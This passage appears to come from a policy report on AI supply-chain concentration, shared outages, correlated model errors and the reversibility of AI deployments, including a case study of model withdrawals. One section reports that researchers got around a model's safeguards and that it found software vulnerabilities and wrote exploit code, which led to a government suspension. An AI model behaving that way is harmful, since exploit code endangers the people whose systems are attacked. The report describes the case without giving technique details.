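| Substitutability | Number of firms using vertically integrated systems | Identifies firms that may have to replace model and cloud together |
| Systemic relevance | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on third-party AI | Reveals whether a failure would reach the most important firms |
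| Systemic relevance | Share of the sector's assets held by firms that rely on third-party AI in this way | Accounts for the size of the firms affected |

The indicators of systemic relevance are coarse. A bank with a tenth of the sector's assets adds ten percentage points to a supplier's asset share, whether AI supports one of the bank's critical operations or all of them. An authority could use the registers for a more precise measure by counting, for each supplier, the critical tasks across the sector for which a replacement would arrive too late. A cloud company with 400 such tasks depending on it deserves attention before one with 4,000 customers who could all leave within an hour.

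### The concentration index

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. Squaring gives extra weight to large suppliers. The index ranges from near zero, when there are many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, when one supplier has the whole market. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

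If four model providers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a sector, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared shares) is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the providers with 40, 20 and 10 percent all run on one cloud and the fourth runs on another, the clouds' shares are 70 and 30 percent, and the index for clouds is 4,900 + 900, or 5,800. A regulator who looked only at the models, the layer that deployers see, would badly underestimate the sector's dependence.

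If both clouds use chips from the same maker, the chip index is 10,000. But a chip shortage takes effect much more slowly than a cloud failure, so chips aren't necessarily the most urgent problem. The index doesn't account for how quickly a disruption takes effect or whether customers could switch in an hour or a year.

The cloud figure of 5,800 assumes that each model provider uses only one cloud. A provider that can move its work between the two clouds is less exposed, if each has room for the extra load. The shares can also mislead, because a supplier with 10 percent of a sector's spending may support half of the sector's critical tasks. An authority should therefore calculate the index for critical tasks as well as for all uses.

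### Whether the bank scoring method could rank AI providers

Bank regulators already have a method for ranking companies by the damage their failure would do. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories:

- Size is the total of the bank's exposures, roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised.
- Interconnectedness covers what the bank owes to other financial firms and what they owe to it.
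- Substitutability covers services that others would struggle to take over, such as payments and the safekeeping of securities.
- Complexity covers holdings that are hard to value or unwind, such as privately negotiated derivatives.
- Cross-border activity covers the bank's claims and debts in other countries.

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank that handles 4 percent of the sample's payments therefore gets 400 points for payments. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, so a bank with scores of 500, 300, 400, 200 and 100 gets 300. A score of 130 or more puts a bank on the list of global systemically important banks, and higher scores bring larger capital requirements. Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank to the list.

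Each category has a plausible equivalent in AI. Size could be the amount of work that deployers send to a provider, and interconnectedness could be the number of other suppliers that build on it. Substitutability could be the provider's share of critical tasks that lack a timely replacement. An authority might measure complexity by counting the layers in which the provider operates, and cross-border activity by counting the countries it serves. With reliable figures, these measures would give a reasonable first ranking of providers within one layer.

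The 130-point threshold would not carry over to model providers. With about 75 banks in the sample, 130 is close to the average score. With five providers, the average would be 2,000, and probably all five would be far above the threshold. The scores are also relative, so if every deployer doubled its reliance on AI, the providers' shares and scores would stay the same while the harm from a failure grew.

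A worse problem is that averaging can give small but essential suppliers too low a score. A popular chatbot company might have 40 percent of the total for size, 30 for interconnectedness, 5 for substitutability, 25 for complexity and 40 for cross-border activity, which gives it a score of 2,800. A small company whose software dispatches ambulances might have 60 percent for substitutability, 1 percent each for size, interconnectedness and complexity, and 0 for cross-border activity. It would score 1,260, less than half as much, though its failure could kill people within minutes.

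The Basel method caps the substitutability category at 500 points, because the category had affected some banks' scores more than the Committee intended. The cap would lower the ambulance company's score further, to 160, and leave the chatbot company's unchanged. An authority that borrowed the method for AI should therefore drop the cap. It should also have a separate rule that puts any supplier on the list if enough critical tasks would stop without a timely replacement, whatever its average score.

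### What financial regulators have found

The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption. Several used the data to identify the providers that firms relied on most, but only a few seemed to focus on how critical the services were. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none more often, although the leading AI model has lately changed about every seven weeks.

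The surveys generally went to financial firms and not to the AI companies, some of which fall outside financial regulators' authority. A cloud company presumably knows which banks rent its machines, so asking it directly could greatly reduce the number of banks that need to be surveyed. Getting this information is one reason for governments to designate critical suppliers for direct oversight.

The FSB ranks the surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA among the richest public sources on these dependencies. The fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October 2026. The table compares it with the previous edition, using figures from the FSB, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

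| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses or systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | About 75% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |

The respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, so the rises are weaker evidence than they look. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also reports that 196 firms responded in 2026 but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey, so the results describe those firms and not the whole sector.

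The top-three shares limit the possible values of the concentration index. For cloud computing, the index would be about 2,080 if three equal providers shared the 79 percent and many tiny ones shared the rest. It would approach 6,240 if one provider had nearly all of the 79 percent. Cloud supply to these firms is therefore highly concentrated by the American standard, however the three divide their share. The same calculation for models gives a range from about 970 to 2,900, so the published share doesn't show whether model supply is highly concentrated. Both shares count relationships between firms and providers, which may not match how much work each provider does.

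Dependence on third parties looks more worrying for the most critical systems. Third parties supplied 53 percent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, compared with 39 percent of all systems. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, yet Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested exit plans. For highly material systems from third parties, 81 percent relied on the supplier's assurances and on contractual arrangements. Much of what regulators learn about these systems may therefore come from the suppliers.

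AI use is also uneven among deployers. The ten largest users accounted for 43 percent of all reported systems and 62 percent of the highly material ones. A regulator with limited staff could learn a lot by thoroughly tracing those ten firms' supply chains. It would still need a simpler survey of small firms, since hundreds of them may share one supplier. The Swiss financial regulator found that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside providers for their AI applications, according to the FSB.

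British regulators now expect firms to do some of this measurement themselves. The FCA's guidance is that firms should understand their supplier concentration, including reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee had earlier accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Regulators may also lack experience with the technology. In a global survey, 40 percent of industry respondents but only 20 percent of regulators reported advanced use of AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

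Outages can be used to check what firms report about their own dependence on AI. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that interruptions to ChatGPT coincided with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors were evidently using the chatbot in ways that no register recorded. A health ministry could similarly compare hospitals' waiting times during an outage with those on ordinary days. If a hospital slowed down but had no AI in its register, the ministry could ask it about AI embedded in other software and staff's use of personal accounts.

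## Finding failures that providers share

A second AI provider protects a deployer only against events that stop one provider but not the other. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several systems meant to back each other up, such as a fire in a data centre that both providers rent. A backup can also fail because the first provider's customers all switch to it at once. Two models can also keep running but make the same mistake, and switching between them then does not help. Outage records help to find shared outages, but finding shared mistakes requires comparing the models' answers.

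### Faults that spread from one supplier

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers around the world. The update made the software read a 21st value from a list of only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. An airline with its main and backup systems in different cities could still have lost both, because both received the same update.

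The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 started when two copies of an automated program that updated an address record interfered with each other and left the record empty. Other programs could then no longer find a widely used database service in northern Virginia. Amazon restored the record in under three hours, but other AWS services that relied on the database took until the afternoon to recover. The outage disrupted Snapchat, Signal, the AI search engine Perplexity and Lloyds Bank in Britain. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, but this did not help because the whole region used the same address record.

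AI providers have had smaller failures of this kind. On 18 November 2025, a networking supplier's faulty configuration made ChatGPT's website fail for some users for about three hours, according to OpenAI (2025). The mobile apps and the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model, kept working. A deployer whose staff used the website could therefore have lost access to a model that was still available through the API.

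On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and the coding tool Codex. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic caused a second disruption (OpenAI, 2026). Full recovery took nearly seven hours. OpenAI's summary did not name the provider. It may have been Microsoft, whose latest published incident report as of early September had the same date and concerned its West US region, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

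### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT failed within about 80 minutes of each other. The timeline below takes its times from Notebookcheck, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and the copy of Anthropic's status updates in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The times for Grok come from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

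| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:37–5:56 | One model, Claude Sonnet 5, has a brief failure |
| 6:26 | Anthropic reports errors in several other Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok goes down |
| 7:43 | A "routing error" begins to block some users from ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 8:25 | Anthropic reports that only Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have problems |
| 9:16 | The remaining Claude models recover |
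| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:07 | Grok recovers |

All three services were down together for either 34 or 93 minutes, depending on when ChatGPT recovered. Ticong's figure of 93 minutes runs from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery. If OpenAI had a fix in place by 8:17, as it said, the overlap was 34 minutes. Xinhua mentions a later period of errors at OpenAI, which may explain some of the difference.

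SpaceXAI attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its "compute center" in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It did not name them, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic also shares the larger data centre described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) with SpaceXAI and the coding tool Cursor.

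The Memphis outage probably contributed to Claude's failure. Claude and Grok started failing within minutes of each other, Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", and SpaceXAI had just apologised to partners like Anthropic. IsDown's summary also mentions "overloaded" errors, which would make sense if Anthropic had suddenly lost machines, although software wrote that summary. But Anthropic did not name a supplier, and it also uses computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, so the fault could have been elsewhere. Claude recovered before Grok, which could mean either that the faults were separate or that Anthropic moved its work to other data centres.

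The evidence connecting ChatGPT to the other two is much weaker. ChatGPT's failure began more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave its own explanation for it. Some outlets blamed Microsoft's East US region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's incident history. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and the networking company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether there was a shared dependency that does not appear on public status pages. Xinhua reported the next day that public information had not confirmed a common cause for the three outages.

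Cursor also had problems that morning, even though it uses models from several providers. It blamed the simultaneous failures of Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Cursor's customers were affected whether or not the two models failed for the same reason.

Providers can also fail together without any machine breaking. If a data-centre owner rents to several AI companies, a change of policy, a court order or a bankruptcy could stop them all. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes Musk as reserving the right to take back computing capacity from AI companies whose AI harms humanity, and notes that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

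### Counting outages

AI outages appear to have become more frequent, but the most widely quoted figures come from users' complaints. Ookla analysed 471 days of American reports to Downdetector, a website where users report outages. It counted a "disruption day" when a service received more than ten times its normal daily number of reports. For the leading AI platforms, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude had 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini had seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

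Some of this rise may come from user growth. If Ookla calculated the normal volume partly from early 2025, when fewer people used Claude, an ordinary fault in 2026 could more easily pass the threshold. The measure also ignores duration, so a ten-minute fault can count the same as a ten-hour one. And it mostly captures faults that people notice at a screen, since those affecting programs that call the API at night are less likely to be reported to a website.

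People can also report faults that don't exist. On 3 September, Downdetector received about 500 reports about Gemini, but Schoon (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* that Google never reported an official outage. Google did acknowledge a narrower problem with newly created API keys. The number of reports also depends heavily on how popular a service is. American reports about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 that day, compared with roughly 1,400 for Claude, though Claude's outage began earlier and may have lasted longer.

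Ookla's total is even less useful for finding shared failures, because it adds up each service's disruption days without showing which ones coincided. Claude had disruptions on 39 of the quarter's 90 days. If the other services' 12 disruption days were unrelated to Claude's, about five would still have fallen on the same dates by chance.

Providers' own records show how long outages lasted, but the providers decide what to include. According to Notebookcheck, over 90 days OpenAI reported 99.64 percent availability for ChatGPT and Anthropic reported 99.4 percent for Claude's website, or roughly eight and 13 hours of downtime. Both figures are averages across many models and types of customer. Status pages can also lag behind events, as on 3 September, when user reports rose before the official entries appeared.

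### How much a second provider helps

Suppose a provider is available 99.5 percent of the time, the figure Anthropic published for its API. It is then down 0.5 percent of the time, or 43.8 hours a year. If a second provider is equally reliable and its failures are unrelated to the first's, both are down at once for 0.5 percent of 0.5 percent of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

If 10 percent of each provider's downtime comes from causes that stop both, neither works for 4.4 hours because of those causes. The remaining 39.4 hours of each provider's downtime overlap by chance for another 0.2 hours, so the total is about 4.6 hours, roughly 21 times as much as with unrelated failures. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If *u* is the fraction of time each provider is down and *β* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, both are down for a fraction *βu* + ((1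 − *β*)*u*)² of the time.

A third provider exposed to the same shared causes of failure would save the deployer only about 11 minutes of downtime a year, because it helps only when the first two fail at the same time by chance. Halving the shared portion of downtime from 10 to 5 percent would save more than two hours. So a deployer may gain more from moving its backup out of a shared data centre than from signing another contract. A third provider is much more valuable if it avoids the shared causes.

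Nobody has published a reliable value of *β* for AI providers, and outage records alone will not soon provide one. Given the availability figures for ChatGPT and Claude's website, unrelated failures would overlap for an average of about three minutes every 90 days. On 3 September, the two services were down together for at least 34 minutes. This could still be chance, because one 34-minute overlap every three years would produce the same average. A deployer would need many years of data to distinguish chance from a common cause, and by then the providers would have changed their suppliers. The deployer will learn more by investigating why each outage happened.

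### When everyone switches at once

Even providers with nothing in common can fail together if one provider's customers overload the others. Suppose a provider carrying 40 percent of a sector's AI traffic fails. The other providers carry 60 percent and have spare capacity equal to a quarter of their load, enough for another 15 percent of the sector's traffic. If all the displaced customers switch, the other providers will lack capacity for 25 percent of the sector's traffic. This can happen even if every deployer has tested its backup successfully, because each test took place when the others weren't switching.

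The surviving providers' existing customers could suffer as well. These providers can handle 75 points of traffic but now receive 100. If they treat all requests equally, a quarter of requests fail, including requests from organisations that never used the failed provider. Programs often retry failed requests automatically. If they retry each request up to twice, traffic settles at around 200 points, because most attempts now fail and lead to further attempts. Fewer than 75 points of requests then get through, because the servers waste capacity on requests that time out.

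OpenAI has had overloads of this kind within its own systems. *Increased errors for ChatGPT* describes an incident in which OpenAI's supplier repaired a database failure, but ChatGPT then failed again because too few web servers were healthy enough to handle the requests. OpenAI believed at the time that users' retries had triggered the second failure. According to OpenAI (2026), a routing change on 14 July 2026 accidentally sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a smaller part of the available capacity and overloaded it for about 40 minutes. In another case, OpenAI found that when a regional copy of a database became unavailable, the remaining copies could not carry the full load.

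Some people suggested that ChatGPT failed on 3 September because many Claude and Grok users had switched to it. The order of events fits this theory, and a routing fault is more likely to show under unusual load. But the 14 July incident shows that a routing mistake can cause an overload without any extra users, and OpenAI did not mention a surge when it explained the September outage. OpenAI could test the theory with its traffic records for the hour before 7:43.

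### When every model is wrong together

Organizations across a sector can also make the same mistake while every provider is running normally. If most hospitals use the same model to assess referrals, a patient it misjudges may get the same wrong answer at each of them. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy.

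Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two employers hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm available to both, and both methods make mistakes. The employers choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, their rankings are identical, including the mistakes.

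Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is worth hiring. In one version of the model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5 for staff and 0.45 for the algorithm, staff put the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time and the algorithm 60.5 percent. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring the best candidate.

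| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own staff | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each employer improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 43.9 percent chance of hiring the best candidate, compared with 44.2 percent if both had relied on staff. When the shared list wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither employer hires that person. With separate lists, the second employer may hire a candidate the first wrongly passed over.

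The loss in this example is small, and once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 62 percent of the time, both employers do better by sharing it. *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, by Peng and Garg, also found a benefit in a model with many employers and applicants. A shared algorithm tended to select weaker applicants, but it matched more of them with their first choice. So although monoculture can do harm, a sector may be better off with one excellent model than with several poor ones.

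Models from different companies can still share failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The questions had four options, so two models choosing randomly among the three wrong ones would have agreed a third of the time.

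Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes. They also found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate models, even across different companies and designs. A deployer that chooses the two best models may therefore get less protection than it expects. Companies often train on much of the same public text, and some train models on the output of other models. Either practice could produce shared mistakes.

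Part of the agreement has less worrying explanations. Test writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and people fall for them too. Public tests also contain some questions whose official answer is wrong, so two good models can appear to share a mistake when both are right. This could be especially common among the best models, which have fewer real mistakes left. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) adjusted for the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracy, and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. But it too relied on public test questions, so its result does not settle whether the same is true of hospital referrals or benefit claims.

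The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes on these tests, so the number of shared mistakes could fall even as the remaining mistakes become more alike.

### Checks that expose shared causes

A deployer can start with its register of suppliers and compare its main system with its backup, one component at a time. Comparing only the providers' names and cloud companies can miss a shared dependency. After May 2026, a deployer using Claude and Grok needed to know that both providers used computing in Memphis, which a list of the large cloud companies would not have shown. The deployer should also ask who supplies the network connection, the login system and the security software, and who could end the computing lease. After the CrowdStrike outage, software that reaches both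 systems in the same automatic update deserves particular attention. The deployer can ask to receive such updates on the backup a day or two later, although the delay leaves the backup exposed for longer if the update fixes a security flaw.

Suppliers may be unable to answer all of these questions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using AI may not know about risks that arise further up the supply chain. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from an interaction between two suppliers' products, so that neither supplier could have found it alone.

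Past outages can supply some of this missing information. The deployer should log its own failed requests to each provider, since providers' status pages may be updated late and may cover models it doesn't use. It can compare the logs and ask for an explanation of every overlap. Contracts should require providers to name the supplier responsible for a serious outage, at least in confidence. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that organisations cannot judge the risk of a repeat when several providers fail together without a clear cause.

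Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether staff can finish the same task with the fallback. This tests the switch well, but it cannot reveal that both depend on the same data centre, because the data centre keeps working during the test. To find shared causes of failure, the deployer has to block a component instead of a provider. It could cut its test systems off from one cloud region or disable the usual login service, then check whether both the main model and the fallback stop working. It can block only components it controls or can reach, so it has to ask providers to run the tests on their internal systems and share the results.

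Finding shared mistakes requires a different test, using cases whose correct answers the deployer already knows. Suppose the benefits office gives two models 1,000 old letters and each misfiles 50. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both misfile only about two or three of the same letters. If they both misfile the same 20, the backup repeats 40 percent of the main model's mistakes. The office may also plan to have staff check letters on which the models disagree. If the models choose the same wrong pile for 12 of the 20 letters, this check will miss all 12. Staff should sort some of the same letters without seeing the models' answers. If they make the same mistakes, the letters may be ambiguous, and a third model is unlikely to help.

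A single deployer cannot find out whether its backup provider would cope if everyone switched to it at once, because the deployer cannot make the others switch. It can ask the provider how much capacity is reserved for emergencies and how many customers have been promised that capacity. If 20 hospitals have each been promised the same spare machines, only an authority that sees all 20 contracts will notice. Before an outage happens, the authority could add up each provider's promises and compare the total with the spare capacity the provider can demonstrate.

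## Why a deployment should be reversible

A deployment is reversible if the deployer can withdraw or replace the AI system within a stated time and at a bearable cost. This matters because organisations usually learn how an AI system affects their work only after relying on it for a while, and by then they may be unable to stop using it. The argument is strong for essential services and weaker for uses where a failure mostly hurts the deployer itself. But a deployer whose failure would hurt other people often has too little reason to pay for reversibility.

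### Finding out before it is too late to change

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time many people use the technology and its effects are visible, changing it has become slow and expensive. The benefits office from the earlier example could have dropped its language model in an afternoon during the first month, before any claimants had appealed. After two years of appeals, the office knows which letters the model misfiles, but switching costs $250,000.

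A deployer can ease the Collingridge dilemma by trying to learn a system's effects sooner, through trials and monitoring, or by keeping the system easy to change for longer. Collingridge had little faith in forecasts and favoured technologies that stay easy to correct.

Economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Developers can wait and build later, but nobody can undo the development. Someone who expects to learn more should therefore be more reluctant to develop than someone who ignores that prospect, even if both are indifferent to risk. This difference is called the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It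 exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

Suppose a hospital group could rebuild its admissions around an AI system so thoroughly that it could not go back. The system would bring $10 million in benefits in the first year. After that, there is a 70 percent chance that it works well and brings another $50 million, and a 30 percent chance that it works badly and costs $60 million. The table shows what each choice is worth on average.

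| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 60 | 27 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then commit | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 60 | 17 |
| Wait a year, learn which case it is, and commit only if it is the good one | 0.7 × 50 | 35 |

Committing now looks like a good investment at $27 million, but waiting a year and learning is worth $8 million more. The quasi-option value, which is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, is $18 million. Waiting also costs $10 million in lost benefits, which leaves a net value of $8 million. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how the quasi-option value relates to this net value, which is the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made familiar to investors. The hospital group should use the net figure when deciding whether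 to wait.

The calculation assumes that the group will learn something by waiting a year. If Collingridge was right that people learn most about a technology by using it, the group may learn little unless other hospitals go first. If every hospital waits for the others, nobody learns anything and they all end up with the $17 million option.

A better choice is to deploy now but keep the ability to withdraw the AI. Suppose it costs $2 million to keep the old admissions system ready and $5 million to return to it if the AI works badly. The average value is then 10 − 2 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 5, or $41.5 million, which is higher than for either committing or waiting. So the option-value argument supports reversible deployment more strongly than delay, at least where withdrawing the AI undoes the harm.

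### Why deployers skip fallbacks worth having

Suppose a deployer has a 5 percent chance each year of having to withdraw its AI system. The provider might shut the model down, a regulator might ban it, or someone might find a serious fault. Withdrawal costs $40 million without a fallback and $5 million with one, and the fallback costs $500,000 a year to maintain. The expected annual cost is then $2 million without the fallback (5 percent of $40 million) and $750,000 with it (5 percent of $5 million, plus $500,000 for upkeep).

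The fallback costs $0.5 million a year and saves $35 million whenever a withdrawal happens, so it pays for itself if the yearly probability of a withdrawal is above 0.5 ÷ 35, or about 1.4 percent, which is once in 70 years. Because this threshold is so low, a deployer doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk to judge whether it is higher.

But much of the $40 million may fall on other people, such as patients whose operations the hospital postpones or claimants who go without money. If the deployer bears only a fifth of the loss in each case, withdrawal costs it $8 million without a fallback and $1 million with one. The fallback then saves the deployer $7 million per withdrawal, so its cost of $500,000 a year is worth paying only if the annual probability of withdrawal is above 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 7.1 percent. At 5 percent, the deployer saves $150,000 a year on average by going without the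 fallback, while everyone else loses an average of $1.4 million.

A deployer that bears the whole loss may make the same choice if it expects a rescue. Suppose it believes the government would keep the system running in four cases out of five. It then sees only a 1 percent chance of having to withdraw, which is below the 1.4 percent threshold. If most deployers in a sector reason this way, they will have no fallback, and a withdrawal will cost each of them $40 million instead of $5 million. Officials will then probably keep the system running, as the deployers expected.

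This is the economic case for public rules. A government could require fallbacks for certain uses, pay for part of them, or make deployers liable for more of the harm. In the example, either a subsidy of slightly more than $150,000 a year or liability for about 29 percent of the loss would be enough. The case is much weaker for a company that uses AI to write its advertisements, because that company would itself bear most of the loss if the AI became unavailable.

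### Recalling a dangerous model

The safety argument for reversibility is that a government or provider can recall a dangerous model only if its users can manage without it. In the earlier example of a flawed model, withdrawal had come to cost $20 billion, so officials had to believe the chance of disaster was at least 20 percent before acting. If fallbacks cut that cost in the same proportion as for the deployer above, from 40 to 5, withdrawal would cost $2.5 billion and the threshold would drop to 2.5 percent. The lower threshold could matter a great deal, since early evidence of a new danger is likely to be weak.

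A fallback helps with a recall only if it lacks the flaw that prompted the recall. A second model may share that flaw, in which case the deployer needs people or simpler software instead. Recall also works only for models that run on machines the provider controls. If a company has published a model's files, it can ask people to delete their copies but can't make them.

### Withdrawals since 2025

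Companies and governments have already withdrawn models from users several times, or tried to. None of these models was essential to a whole sector. The amount of warning people had varied widely.

| Model and users | Notice | Alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Back within days for paying subscribers |
| Claude at the Pentagon, from March 2026 | 180 days | Other companies' models | Ban still in force in late November 2026 |
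| Claude Fable 5, all users, June 2026 | None | Other Claude models | Back after 19 days, with stricter filters |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, November 2026 | 76 days | Users' own contracts with OpenAI, or other models | Never took effect |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's API, December 2026 | Six months | Newer OpenAI models | Scheduled for 11 December |

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 came closest to a safety recall. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *Fable’s Return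 and Fallout* describes the suspension as the first time a government's intervention had halted general access to a model.

The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon got around the model's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the suspension removed little danger, because an attacker could have used another model.

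Anthropic complained mainly about the evidence, but it also cited the number of users. This was three days after release, when hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5. A provider could make the same argument much more forcefully about a model that hospitals had used for two years.

The disruption was probably mild for most customers, since Anthropic's other models kept working. Vercel passes developers' requests on to many models. Its notice, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, told developers that they could still use other Claude models but that nobody knew whether Fable 5 would return. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

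Fable 5 also came back with a new filter trained by Anthropic. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before, and some users complained that the model had become worse. A deployer that had waited for Fable 5 to return would have needed to test it again.

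The Pentagon's ban on Claude is a harder test of reversibility, because Claude was already running on classified military networks. Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans to remove the company from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

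Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one law, calling that designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the second designation as binding despite the California ruling.

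On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely, given the court's record in similar cases.

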